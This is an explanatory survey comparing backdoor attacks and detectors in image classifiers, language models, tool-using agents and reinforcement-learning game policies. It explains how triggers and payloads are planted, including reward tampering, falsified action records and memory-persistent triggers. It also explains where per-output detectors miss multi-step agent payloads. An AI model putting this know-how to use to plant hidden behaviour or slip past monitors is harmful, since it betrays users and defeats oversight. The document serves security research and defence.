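# Backdoors in multi-step agents compared with backdoors in single-output classifiers

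## Backdoors in image classifiers, their detectors, and how an agent differs

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning system. The system works normally on ordinary inputs, but when a particular feature or event (the trigger) appears in its input, it switches to behaviour the attacker chose (the payload). Attackers can plant backdoors because most organisations pay outside firms to train their models, gather training data from strangers, or download finished models from public repositories. Ordinary testing seldom reveals the tampering because test sets almost never contain the trigger.

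Much of the early research dealt with image classifiers, which take one picture and return one label from a fixed list. More recent work deals with agents, which are programs that choose one action after another to play a game, steer a robot, or use a language model to browse, shop and write code. The payload in a classifier is a wrong label, whereas in an agent it can be a course of action in which no single move looks out of place. A detector that judges one output at a time may find nothing wrong with such a sequence.

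### A stop sign with a sticker

The standard example is a classifier that reads road signs. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a user who outsources the training of a neural network and accepts the result only if it scores well on images the user has held back. The attacker does the training and must therefore return a network that passes this check but still misreads the signs they target.

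Gu and colleagues' network located and classified traffic signs in pictures from a car-mounted camera. The dataset held 8,612 images of American signs in three classes: stop signs, speed limits and warnings. The trigger was a yellow square, about as large as a Post-it note, near the bottom of the sign. The payload was labeling a stop sign as a speed limit sign. They also tried replacing the square with a small picture of a bomb or a flower.

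| | Honest network | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on clean images | 90.0% | 89.3% | 87.1% | 90.2% |
| Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs | 88.3% | 82.9% | 76.3% | 84.7% |
| Patched stop signs labelled "speed limit" | – | 90.3% | 94.2% | 93.7% |

The researchers then stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

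The networks with the square and flower backdoors would pass almost any acceptance test based on average accuracy. But accuracy on the speed-limit class, shown in the middle row of the table, fell by between about 4 and 12 percentage points. A user might have noticed this by comparing each class's accuracy with that of an honestly trained network, but users who outsource training usually don't have one.

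The attack success rate is the share of triggered cases in which the payload occurs, which is 90.3% for the yellow square in the stop sign example. The false-trigger rate is the share of cases without the trigger in which the payload still occurs, here the share of unpatched stop signs classified as speed limits. The published accuracy figures give only an upper bound on this rate. The network with the yellow-square backdoor recognised 87.8% of unpatched stop signs, so its false-trigger rate is at most 12.2%. The network without a backdoor misclassified 10.3% of the same signs. An attacker wants a high attack success rate and a false-trigger rate near zero, because a backdoor that fires without its trigger is easy to notice.

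Two further measures describe the detector rather than the backdoor. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that the detector flags. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen bad case a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A detector that guesses ranks a patched sign above a clean one half the time and has an AUROC of 0.5, while a perfect detector always does and has an AUROC of 1. AUROC covers all alarm thresholds, so it is useful for comparing detectors, but it is a poor guide to how one will perform in daily use. Even with a 1% false-alarm rate, a detector on a camera that sees 10,000 clean signs a day produces about 100 false alarms a day.

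Gu and colleagues also examined a network with a related payload, a random wrong label on any patched sign. In its last convolutional layer, they found three groups of neurons that became active only when the patch was present. The backdoor also partly survived retraining. When they adapted a tampered network from American to Swedish signs, its accuracy was 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on patched ones, whereas the same patch lowered an untampered counterpart's accuracy by only 2.5 points.

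### Three classic detectors

Three detectors published in 2018 and 2019 approached the problem from different ends: the finished model, the incoming image and the training data.

Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, started from the finished model. Their reasoning was that a trigger has to turn nearly any image into the target label, so a small patch is enough to force that label. Forcing any other label on every image should take a much larger alteration. The method therefore searches, for each label in turn, for the smallest patch that forces it. A mask $m$ marks which pixels to overwrite and how strongly, and a pattern $\Delta$ holds the colours to put there, so that an image $x$ becomes

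$$A(x,m,\Delta) = (1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot \Delta .$$

For a candidate label $y_t$, the search solves

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\; \ell\big(y_t,\, f(A(x,m,\Delta))\big) + \lambda\,|m| \qquad \text{over clean images } x .$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, and the loss $\ell$ is large when the patched image does not receive label $y_t$. The second term, $|m|$, sums the values in the mask and so penalises large patches. The search adjusts the weight $\lambda$ so that the patch still produces label $y_t$ on more than 99% of the clean images.

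The result is one patch size per label, and an outlier test then looks for a label whose patch is suspiciously small. It takes the median of all the sizes, measures how far each size lies from it, and takes the median of those distances (the median absolute deviation, or MAD). The anomaly index of label $i$, with patch size $s_i$, is

$$\frac{|s_i - \mathrm{median}(s)|}{1.4826 \cdot \mathrm{MAD}} .$$

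The constant puts the index on the scale of a normal distribution. A label counts as infected if its index is above 2 and its trigger is smaller than the median.

Wang and colleagues tried this on a German traffic-sign classifier, running one search for each of its 43 labels. The recovered patch lay in the same corner as the real trigger and was nearly the same size, 14.7 compared with 16. Across six infected models for signs, digits and faces, the highest index was always above 3, while in the matching clean models it stayed below 2. The test was less precise in identifying which labels were infected. In a face-recognition model with 1,283 labels, it flagged the infected label and 23 clean ones. The full search of that model took 5.2 hours, at 14.6 seconds a label, and the researchers cut this to 1.3 hours by dropping unpromising labels early.

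The method needs the model, some clean labelled images, and a list of labels, most of them uninfected. The trigger must also be small, fixed in shape and effective on any image. Each of these conditions can fail. For example, a trigger that covers the whole picture leaves no small patch to find. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) pointed out that such searches miss triggers that aren't patches, such as a change of image style.

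STRIP, from Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, leaves the model alone and examines each image as it arrives. The detector makes $N$ copies of the image, blends each with a different clean picture, and runs all of them through the classifier. A clean handwritten 8 blended with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7 gives a scatter of answers. An 8 with the trigger in the corner gives the attacker's digit every time, because the trigger outweighs everything else in the picture. Entropy puts a number on the scatter:

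$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_{n,i}\,\log_2 y_{n,i},$$

where $y_{n,i}$ is the probability that the classifier gives to class $i$ on the $n$-th blend, out of $M$ classes. Low entropy means that the predictions stay too certain. The defender has no triggered examples, so the threshold comes from clean images alone: measure their entropy, choose an acceptable false-alarm rate such as 1%, and put the cut-off at that point of the distribution.

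On the German signs, STRIP missed none of 2,000 triggered images at a 1% false-alarm rate. It needed only ten blends there, which added about 6 milliseconds to a prediction that took under 5. In one of the digit experiments, it missed 1.85% of triggered images, above the paper's headline figure of under 1%.

Those results hold for triggers that work on any image. Gao and colleagues also built a backdoor that worked when the trigger appeared on images from seven chosen classes (98.2% success) but mostly failed on others, such as ships (19.7%) and trucks (12.4%). They concluded that STRIP appears ineffective against this backdoor if the defender has only clean images. The *BadNets* attack relabelled only stop signs, so it is closer to this class-specific backdoor than to one that works on any image.

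Activation clustering works on the training data. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, observed that a genuine speed-limit sign and a patched stop sign may get the same label for different reasons, and that the difference ought to show inside the network. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Train the network on the suspect data.
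2. Feed every training example back in and record the activations of the last hidden layer.
3. Group the examples by label, and compress each example's activations to about ten numbers.
4. Split each group into two clusters.
5. Decide whether one of the clusters is poison, that is, tampered training examples.

The last step needs care because the algorithm always returns two clusters, even when the data is clean. The most reliable check was to retrain without the suspect cluster and have the new model classify it. If the new model labels most of the cluster's "speed limits" as stop signs, they are poison. Checks that need no retraining compare the sizes of the two clusters or measure how cleanly they separate (the silhouette score). Both assume that poison is the minority within a label, and both can fail. Some clean digit classes split 70 to 30, and two of the ten poisoned classes had silhouette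 scores no higher than those of some clean ones.

On American traffic signs with a Post-it-like trigger, Chen and colleagues separated poisoned from clean examples without error at poison rates of 15% and 33%. (The poison rate is the amount of tampered data relative to clean data, and each study defines it in its own way.) According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), the two groups no longer separate well when the trigger is as subtle as a single pixel in a small colour photograph. The bigger practical limit is access to the training data, which someone who downloads a finished model rarely gets.

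All three methods also treat each input as self-contained, which is reasonable for a photograph of a road sign. Neural Cleanse can process its clean images in any order. STRIP tests each image separately, and can run the classifier on ten altered copies because a discarded prediction has no consequences. Activation clustering records one set of activations per example.

### Language models that give a single answer

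The assumption about labels failed with language models, and the others failed later with agents. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so a search like Neural Cleanse has no short list of outputs to work through. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) adds that a backdoor in such a model controls the whole course of the text, which makes the responsible neurons harder to isolate than in a classifier. Defences have moved from searching through possible outputs to monitoring the output as the model produces it.

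*ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's confidence to detect triggered answers. A backdoored model gives very high probability to the tokens of its payload, because training repeated that one sentence far more often than any clean answer. In normal text, there are points where several next words are plausible. The detector counts consecutive tokens to which the model gave more than 99% probability and stops the output when the count reaches ten, which adds almost no computation. On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, it caught on average between 97.0% and 99.4% of triggered answers, depending on the dataset, with false-alarm rates between 1.7% and 7.8%. On a Qwen model, the average false-alarm rate reached 18.6% on one dataset, possibly because the model's training data already included similar questions.

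For comparison, the same study ran ONION, an older filter that deletes words that make a sentence read oddly. It caught 4% to 20% on average, largely because triggers based on sentence structure or literary style contain no odd word to delete.

ConfGuard depends on the payload having fixed wording. If an attacker's payload is a slanted recommendation that the model phrases differently each time, the output would not necessarily contain the run of high-confidence tokens that ConfGuard detects.

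*SpecGuard* (Wen, Salem and colleagues, 2026) avoids that dependence by comparing two models. To speed up generation, many services already run a small "draft" model that proposes the next few tokens, which the large model then accepts or rejects. If the draft model is clean and the large one has a backdoor, the trigger should make them disagree and lower the acceptance rate. The service already computes these acceptances, so the detector only has to count them.

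The underlying mathematics is short. Write $p_c$ for the large model's next-token probabilities in normal operation and $q$ for the draft's. Total variation distance, TV, is 0 when two distributions agree completely and 1 when they share nothing. The expected acceptance rate equals 1 minus the distance between the two models, and from this follows a lower bound on its fall when a backdoor fires:

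$$\alpha_{\text{clean}} - \alpha_{\text{triggered}} \;\ge\; \mathrm{ASR}\cdot\delta^{*} - 2\,\mathrm{TV}(p_c,q).$$

ASR is the attack success rate and $\delta^{*}$ is the distance between the payload and normal behaviour. Suppose the attack works 90% of the time and $\delta^{*}$ is 0.8. If the two models normally differ by 0.2, the acceptance rate must fall by at least 0.32. If they normally differ by 0.4, the right-hand side is negative, so the bound doesn't guarantee any fall, although the detector may still work. An attacker can shrink the signal by making the payload resemble normal behaviour. Wen and colleagues treat this as a weakening of the attack, which is true for payloads like the fixed responses they trained into their models. But if an agent's harmful action is an ordinary action in the wrong place, resembling normal behaviour could weaken the attack much less.

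They report strong detection for four kinds of backdoor in three model families. They count system prompts, retrieved documents and tool outputs as part of the input, so the trigger need not come from the user. The detector still evaluates one response at a time.

Other defences examine the text itself. *Critical-CoT* (2026) checks a model's written reasoning and finds 94–99% of the reasoning steps that an attacker has injected through examples in the prompt. A strong language model can also flag suspicious prompts. When GPT-4 did this in *AutoBackdoor* (2025), it caught nearly all classic nonsense-word triggers and 40–70% of stealthier ones, but often missed triggers that another AI system had written to sound natural.

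Users can also check a model they have just downloaded. Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, fed a model's output back to it as the next input, up to ten times, so that the text would drift towards whatever the model had learned in fine-tuning. They found backdoors in five of six models. A single starting prompt worked only 19.2% of the time, so the test needs many prompts, and someone has to recognise the malicious text when it appears. That was easier in this study because the payloads were explicit malicious strings.

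As of late 2026, per-output detection for language models works fairly well when the payload is a fixed string or an abrupt change of behaviour, but much less well when the payload is varied and sounds natural.

### From one answer to a loop of actions

Unlike a single-output classifier, an agent acts repeatedly. It receives an observation, chooses an action, and gets a new observation that depends partly on what it did. For a coding agent, the first observation might be a request to repair a failing test, the first action a command to list the files, and the next observation the list. Each round is a step, and the ordered record of a run's steps is the trajectory. Language-model agents usually also write out a thought at each step. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, executes its tool calls and returns the results.

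The function by which an agent picks its next action is its policy. A classifier computes a label from one input, $y = f(x)$. An agent's policy can depend on everything that has happened so far:

$$a_t \sim \pi(\,\cdot \mid h_t), \qquad h_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t),$$

where $o$ stands for observations and $a$ for actions. Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Kerkoporta*, describe coding agents in the same way: the context at each step is the previous context plus the latest action and its result. They also keep the classifier's two attack measures, with a tool call in the place of the label. The attack success rate becomes the share of triggered runs in which the model issues the attacker's call, and the false-trigger rate the share of clean runs in which it does so anyway.

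Guo and Huang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, treat a backdoored game-playing policy as two policies behind a switch, one that plays to win and one that plays to lose. In symbols,

$$\pi(a \mid s) = (1-z)\,\pi_{W}(a \mid s) + z\,\pi_{L}(a \mid s),$$

where $s$ is the state of the game, $W$ and $L$ mark the winning and the losing policy, and the switch $z$ is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 when it is not. They call the trigger in an image classifier stateless, meaning that it is either in the picture or not. In an agent the trigger may instead be a sequence, such as an opponent's particular series of moves, or two tool results that arrive several steps apart. No single observation need contain it.

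Something similar is true of the payload. The probability of a whole run, given the first observation, is a product over its steps:

$$P(\text{run}) = \prod_{t} \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\; P(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t).$$

Each action an agent takes can look normal while the run as a whole does what the attacker wants. For example, coding agents routinely read configuration files and make network requests, but a backdoored agent could steal a password by reading it from a file and then sending it to a stranger.

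The harmful behavior a detector can catch depends on how much of the agent's run it checks. A per-output detector checks one item in isolation, either a single step or the final answer. A trajectory-level detector checks several steps together. If it uses only the steps taken so far, it is called a prefix detector, and it can flag a problem while the operator can still stop the run. Checking only the final answer is particularly weak, because an agent can take a harmful step along the way and still deliver a correct result.

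The classic detectors are hard to apply to agents. STRIP could blend or alter one observation and compare the agent's next actions, as long as nobody executes them. Comparing whole runs would require a separate copy of the environment for each variant, because actions such as sending an email or deleting a file change the environment for later steps. Neural Cleanse, which searches for a trigger patch, performed close to chance when Guo and Huang tested it on game policies with hard-coded backdoors (AUROC near 0.5).

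The number of possible payloads also grows very fast. A sign classifier with 43 labels calls for 43 patch searches. An agent that picks one of 20 tools at each of 14 steps can produce

$$20^{14} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{18}$$

different sequences of tools, before counting the file names, addresses and commands that go with each call. At the 14.6 seconds per label that Neural Cleanse needed for its face model, one search per sequence would take roughly 760 billion years.

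Detection may still be feasible, because the figure applies only to a defender who tries every sequence. Even the face-model study, in the faster version of its method, ran the full search on only 200 of the 1,283 labels. Ordinary text allows even more combinations, since a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens gives more than $10^{18}$ within five tokens, and ConfGuard copes by reading only the answer it is given. A defender of an agent can likewise watch the current trajectory, compare it with normal runs, or look for a few dangerous combinations, such as reading a secret and then sending it out. Restricting permissions also helps, because it rules out every sequence that uses a blocked tool. The defender must still decide which steps to read together, which was not necessary in the stop-sign example.

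### Weights and surroundings

An agent also gives the attacker more places to hide a backdoor. A classifier is little more than its weights, the numbers learned in training, but an agent also has a memory, files, tool descriptions and standing instructions, any of which can hold a conditional behaviour.

When a backdoor is in the weights, the model has learned to link the trigger to the payload, but the trigger can still come from outside. In the attack that Syros and colleagues studied, the victim downloads a tampered model, and the trigger later appears in the result of a tool call. The trigger can be a meaningless string of characters, which contains no instruction for an untampered model to follow. Cleaning the files removes that copy of the trigger, but the model will still respond if the trigger appears again.

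When the backdoor is in the agent's surroundings, the model itself may be sound. The attacker has planted text that contains both the condition and the instruction, such as an instruction in the agent's memory to prefer a certain supplier whenever it orders printer ink. A clean model in the same surroundings may well behave the same way, and deleting the text removes the behaviour. *SLIP* (Wu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) addresses a case of this type, in which the backdoor is in the hidden system instructions of a customised language-model agent. Its defence has the model extract the phrases that matter for the task, then discards those with an abnormally strong link to one answer. This reduced the average attack success rate to 25.13% of triggered cases.

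Which detectors can work depends on where the backdoor is stored. A method that examines weights will find nothing wrong with a clean model that follows a poisoned note. SpecGuard would probably lose some of its signal too, since the draft model reads the same note as the large one and may also follow it. Wen and colleagues warn that the gap can shrink or change sign when the draft tracks the triggered behaviour. The natural defence against planted text is to check what enters memory and files, and who wrote it.

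An ordinary prompt injection is a different attack, though people often group it with backdoors. It is an instruction inside something the agent reads while working, such as a hidden command on a web page to forward the user's mail. The attacker doesn't need to tamper with the model, and intends the instruction to take effect in the run in which the agent reads it. A planted backdoor stays dormant until its condition occurs, perhaps weeks later and in a conversation with somebody else. A backdoor in the weights doesn't need a readable instruction, so a filter that scans incoming text for commands can miss its trigger. The categories overlap in practice, since an attacker may well use a prompt injection to get the planted note into the agent's memory.

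## Game-playing policies: triggers that change one action and triggers that lose the game

Early research on backdoors in agents dealt with video-game players and simulated robots. These agents learn by reinforcement learning, which means by trial and error and not from labelled examples. At each step $t$ the agent observes a state $s_t$ (say, the last few screens of an Atari game), takes an action $a_t$ (moving a paddle left) and receives a reward $r_t$ (a point for a broken brick). Training adjusts the policy so that it collects as large a discounted return as possible:

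$$G_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much future rewards count. At 0.99, a point received 100 steps from now counts as about 0.37 of a point received now. The value of a state, $V(s)$, is the return the agent can expect from that state onwards.

In the stop-sign attack, the attacker put a square on some training pictures and changed their labels. Because a game has no labels to change, the attacker must instead make the action they want seem to lead to more reward than every other action whenever the trigger is present. Most attacks do this by tampering with rewards.

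### A patch on an Atari screen

Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019), in *TrojDRL*, planted such a backdoor in policies for six Atari games. The trigger was a 3-by-3-pixel patch in the top left corner of the screen, and the payload was one fixed action. On training screens with the patch, the agent received a reward of +1 for the target action and −1 for any other. The researchers altered 20,000 of 80 million training screens, a poison rate of 0.025%.

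The finished policies chose the target action on 99% to 100% of patched screens and played about as well as normal policies on clean ones. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, Kiourti and colleagues added the patch at a random moment in a game and kept it on screen until the agent lost a life. The backdoored policy lasted 24 screens on average, compared with 723 for an untampered policy shown the same patch. The ball takes roughly 20 screens to return to the paddle, so the backdoored agent usually missed it almost at once. Without the patch, the backdoored policy lasted 660 screens and the untampered one 613.

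An attacker who could alter the screens and rewards during training, but not the agent's actions, did nearly as well (26 screens). An untargeted version, in which the patch made the policy act at random, also did nearly as well (20 screens).

This attack is close to a classifier backdoor, because the policy takes in a picture and returns one of a few actions, much as a sign classifier returns one of a few labels. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), the evaluation team of TrojAI, an American research programme on backdoors, moved on to tasks without images because it found this approach too similar to the image backdoors it was already building.

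The classic detectors worked only partly on game-playing policies. Kiourti and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on the Breakout policy, searching for a patch for each of the game's four actions. It recovered something close to the real patch when the trigger caused a single action. It failed on the untargeted version, where the patch does not push the policy toward any particular action, so no action stands out as unusually easy to trigger.

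Activation clustering failed even on the single-action backdoor. The training data contained too few poisoned screens for them to form their own cluster. The method also assumes that a clean network produces each output for one reason, but this policy seemed to choose the target action for two different reasons in ordinary play. Even when the researchers raised the share of patched screens in the sample to 10%, the algorithm put those screens inside one of the clean clusters. Splitting the data into three clusters separated them, but a defender who didn't already know which screens were poisoned would have had no reason to choose three.

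Retraining without the suspect examples is the most reliable check for a classifier, but it is also hard to apply to a game-playing agent. Letting the agent play again in the same environment could expose it to more poisoned data, and retraining it as a classifier on the remaining screens would require knowing the correct action for each screen, and no such labels exist.

### Why a fixed reward can fail

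TrojDRL uses the same rewards in every game. *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) proved that for any fixed reward there is some task in which the backdoor fails, because an agent weighs the attacker's bonus against all the reward it expects later.

A game with a single decision makes this concrete. The example comes from a later paper by the same three researchers, Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2024), *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*. A good action leads to a state that pays 1 point per step for ever, and a bad action ends the game with nothing. The attacker wants the bad action whenever the trigger appears. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the good action brings a later return of

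$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} = 99 .$$

If the attacker gives a reward of +1 for the bad action and −1 for the good one, the totals are 1 for the bad action and 98 for the good one, so the agent learns to ignore the trigger. The attacker would need a bonus and penalty of about 50 points each to make the agent choose the bad action. The required bonus and penalty grow without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

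A larger bonus doesn't always help either. In one counterexample in *SleeperNets*, the good action leads to more states where the trigger can appear. The agent can collect the bonus there too, so raising it makes both actions more attractive. In another, the agent can take a short or a long route to the finish. The long route passes through more states where the bonus might be available, so the agent learns to take it even when no trigger is present. This happens when $\gamma$ exceeds 1 minus the poison rate, and a user could notice the slower play.

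SleeperNets, the attack that gives the paper its name, adjusts the reward to what the agent stands to earn afterwards. In a triggered state, the tampered reward is

$$r' = \mathbb{1}[a = a^{+}] - \gamma V(s'),$$

where $a^{+}$ is the target action, $s'$ is the next state, and the first term is 1 if the agent took the target action and 0 if it did not. The agent then goes on to collect a return worth $\gamma V(s')$, and the two amounts cancel. What remains is 1 for the target action and 0 for everything else, however good or bad the consequences. In the one-decision game, the good action now brings a reward of −99 followed by a return of 99, a total of 0, while the bad action brings 1. A matching correction one step earlier keeps the value of untriggered states unchanged, which removes the incentive to dawdle.

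Rathbun and colleagues used this to derive two guarantees about the tampered training task. A policy is optimal in triggered states if and only if it always takes the target action there. It is optimal in all other states if and only if it is optimal in the original task. An agent that learns the tampered task perfectly therefore acquires a backdoor that always works and does not reduce its performance in ordinary play.

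The proof assumes that triggered states never occur naturally, that each corresponds to exactly one clean state, and that the attacker knows the true values $V$. In practice, the attacker estimates these values from each finished game. The guarantee also covers only optimal policies, which real training merely approximates, so the researchers tested the attack on six tasks. They compared it with a version of TrojDRL that does not change the agent's actions and with a simplified version of BadRL, a 2023 attack that concentrates on the states where the target action does the most harm.

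| Task | Target action | TrojDRL | BadRL | SleeperNets | Normal return kept (SleeperNets) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Move right | 99.8% | 99.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Q*bert | Move right | 98.4% | 47.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Bitcoin trading | Bet everything on a fall | 97.5% | 38.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Safety Car (robot navigation) | Accelerate | 86.7% | 70.6% | 100% | 96.5% |
| Car Racing | Turn right | 73.0% | 44.1% | 100% | 97.0% |
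| Highway Merge (driving) | Merge right | 57.2% | 0.2% | 100% | 99.0% |

The middle columns give attack success rates at each attack's best setting. TrojDRL reached 73.0% in Car Racing, but the policy kept only 26.6% of its normal return, so any user who tested it would have rejected it. SleeperNets also needed very low poisoning rates, as low as 0.0006% in the trading task, far below the rate at which activation clustering had already failed against TrojDRL.

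These success rates measure single actions. The researchers recorded a clean game, added the trigger to every observation, and calculated how likely the policy was to choose the target action. The score did not include the consequences of that action, which in some tasks would be small. For example, the trading agent can reverse a bad bet the next day, so one appearance of the trigger exposes it to one day's price change.

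### Attacks that keep rewards within bounds

A reward of −99 is easy to spot in a game whose rewards lie between 0 and 1. In Q*bert, which has that range, the tampered rewards of TrojDRL and SleeperNets reached as high as +6 and as low as −5. Rathbun and colleagues point out that a defender could flag every reward outside the possible range and, in their examples, catch both attacks without false alarms. Many training programs also routinely clip rewards to a fixed range, which removes most of the attacker's influence.

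Their adversarial inception attack, Q-Incept, overcomes both obstacles by falsifying the record of what the agent did. When the agent makes a good move, the attack adds the trigger to the record and replaces the move with the target action, but keeps the good outcome that the real move produced. The agent therefore learns that the target action leads to good outcomes when the trigger is present. In the one-decision game, the bad action now appears to be worth 100 and the good one 99, while every reward stays between 0 and 1. Rathbun and colleagues proved guarantees for Q-Incept similar to those for SleeperNets.

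They then compared the attacks on seven tasks, with all rewards held within their natural limits.

| Task | Poison rate | TrojDRL | SleeperNets | Q-Incept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.1% | 99.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Safety Car | 0.1% | 54.0% | 87.0% | 100% |
| Q*bert | 0.3% | 22.5% | 55.6% | 100% |
| Pac-Man | 0.3% | 13.5% | 11.3% | 100% |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 4.4% | 0.0% | 100% |
| CAGE-2 (defending a computer network) | 1% | 5.6% | 0.1% | 93.2% |
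| Highway Merge | 10% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 61.6% |

Limiting rewards stops the older attacks in most of these tasks, but not in Breakout. In Breakout, a player can often stand still for several steps without losing anything, so the agent has little incentive to avoid the target action. In Frogger, one step down at the wrong moment can end the attempt, and the older attacks almost never succeeded.

Highway Merge was hard even for Q-Incept, whose results there varied widely between training runs. The task's rewards are never negative, so the attacker can't punish the agent for ignoring the trigger, and a crash ends the episode immediately. Rathbun and colleagues suggest that a task's setup could itself limit backdoors.

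The attack depends mostly on the false actions. Without them, its success rate on CAGE-2 stayed below 5%. They also leave actions in the training record that the agent never took in the game. A check on rewards would miss this, but a defender who keeps a separate, protected log of the agent's actions could in principle detect it by comparing the log with the training record. That comparison would not help against every attack. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) describes "reward-free" backdoor attacks, in which the threat comes from a compromised simulator and a check on rewards should find nothing.

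Another weakness of fixed rewards is that an amount that works in one task can fail in the next or ruin the agent's ordinary play. *UNIDOOR* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with an attack that monitors both ordinary performance and attack success during training and adjusts the tampered reward accordingly. The paper tests the attack on 11 tasks with 53 backdoor designs, including tasks with several agents and tasks with continuous actions, such as the force on a joint.

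With one backdoor per policy, UNIDOOR had an average attack success rate of 85.0% and kept 93.9% of ordinary performance. TrojDRL's reward scheme reached 57.6%. The next most successful method, which adds a fixed bonus for the target action, reached 73.6% but kept only 75.4% of ordinary performance. UNIDOOR's success rate fell to 67.7% with several backdoors in the same policy. It averaged 74.5% on six simpler tasks when the attack started from a finished policy, as an attacker might do by downloading a model, tampering with it and uploading it again.

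Ma and colleagues also tested keeping the trigger on. In CartPole, a policy that had balanced a pole on a cart for an average of 495 steps dropped it after about 10, sooner than a policy that moves at random. In Lunar Lander, the average score fell from 238 to −859, and every landing failed. An attacker who can make the trigger appear repeatedly can therefore use a one-action payload to make a whole run fail.

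### An opponent that stands still

All these attacks require the attacker to put the trigger into what the agent sees. This is simple in an Atari game but harder in the physical world, where a robot combines several sensors that the attacker doesn't control. One solution is a trigger that keeps working when conditions change. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) designed small printable patches and tested them on a wheeled TurtleBot3 robot, where the attack outperformed earlier ones and left normal behaviour intact.

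An attacker can also trigger the backdoor by taking part in the game. *BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021) studies contests between two simulated bodies, in which the opponent's actions are the trigger. It gives the example of a driver who can change a self-driving car's camera view by driving in front of it, but can't make a landmark vanish from the image. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) uses the term "sequential" for a trigger made up of several actions in a row.

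The payload also has to last longer than one action, because a single bad step seldom loses a wrestling match. The victim has to keep playing badly after the opponent has returned to normal. Wang and colleagues built this behaviour with the kind of switch that Guo and Huang describe, a simple program that plays to win until the trigger appears and then changes to a second policy that fails as fast as possible.

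A buyer could easily find an explicit switch in the code. The researchers therefore recorded matches played by the program containing the switch and trained one neural network, a single set of weights with no visible branch, to imitate them. The recordings left out the switch's setting, so the network had to learn to recognise the trigger from the opponent's movements.

That network needs a memory. A policy that sees only the present state must act the same way in the same state, whether or not the opponent stood still ten steps earlier. A recurrent network carries an internal summary $m_t$ from step to step:

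$$m_t = f(m_{t-1}, o_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\,\cdot \mid m_t),$$

where $o_t$ is the current observation. If the trigger changes the summary at one step, the change can pass to the next summary and the one after that, and it can keep affecting actions when nothing unusual is left to see. Wang and colleagues used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent design that retains information longer than simpler ones. They were not the first to build a backdoor that outlasts its trigger. Rathbun and colleagues credit that to work on recurrent networks by Yang and colleagues in 2019.

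Even an LSTM retains information about the trigger for hundreds of steps at most, and a victim that loses it halfway through the game might recover and win. The backdoor therefore has to make the victim lose quickly, and standing still is often too slow. In a race between two four-legged "ants", a victim that stands still blocks its opponent, which loses time walking around it. The victim loses sooner if it steps aside before stopping.

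Wang and colleagues found such behaviour without designing it by hand for every game. They trained the failing policy to minimise its game reward and added a penalty for every step that passed. The policy lost in 12% to 51% fewer steps than a victim that did nothing. The largest reduction was in a race between two-legged humanoids, where the average fell from 110 steps to 54.

They tested the complete backdoor in four contests. Two were versions of Run to Goal, one with ants and one with humanoids, in which each player tries to reach its own finish line first. In You Shall Not Pass, one humanoid tries to run past another that blocks the way. In Sumo, a player wins by touching the opponent and staying on its feet after the opponent falls. In all four, the trigger was the opponent standing still for a short time. The table gives the share of 1,000 games that the victim won.

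| Contest | Untampered | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, triggered | Triggered, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (ants) | 51.0% | 49.9% | 23.8% | 39.0% |
| Run to Goal (humanoids) | 47.4% | 47.1% | 9.9% | 5.0% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 49.5% | 49.9% | 17.0% | 23.8% |
| Sumo | 35.5% | 28.1% | 10.9% | 22.5% |

The trigger lowered the win rate by 17 to 37 percentage points. Without it, the backdoored policies did about as well as untampered ones in three contests. In Sumo, their win rate was 7 points lower, a drop that careful testing might reveal.

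The drop in wins overstates how often the victim lost. In the humanoid race, its losses fell from 52.2% to 20.8% when the trigger appeared, and ties rose from 0.7% to 69.3%. In Sumo, too, most of the missing wins became ties. The attacker could reliably stop the victim from winning these contests, but the result was often a tie rather than a win for the attacker.

The length of the trigger also matters. In the ant race, the victim won 40.9% of games after the opponent had stood still for 5 steps, but only 5.0% after 100. Wang and colleagues judged their triggers impossible to notice by eye, though a longer pause gives an observer more to see. In every contest except Sumo, the opponent could pause at the start. In Sumo, the pause worked best around step 60, because the game is a tie if a player falls before any contact.

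### A trigger that stays in the policy's memory

Ma and colleagues call backdoors like TrojDRL's "action-level" and backdoors like BackdooRL's "policy-level". An action-level backdoor works much like the sign classifier's backdoor, repeated at every step. The policy chooses the target action while the patch is on the screen and returns to normal play when the patch disappears. An Atari policy that sees the last four screens could react to the patch for at most three steps after it disappears.

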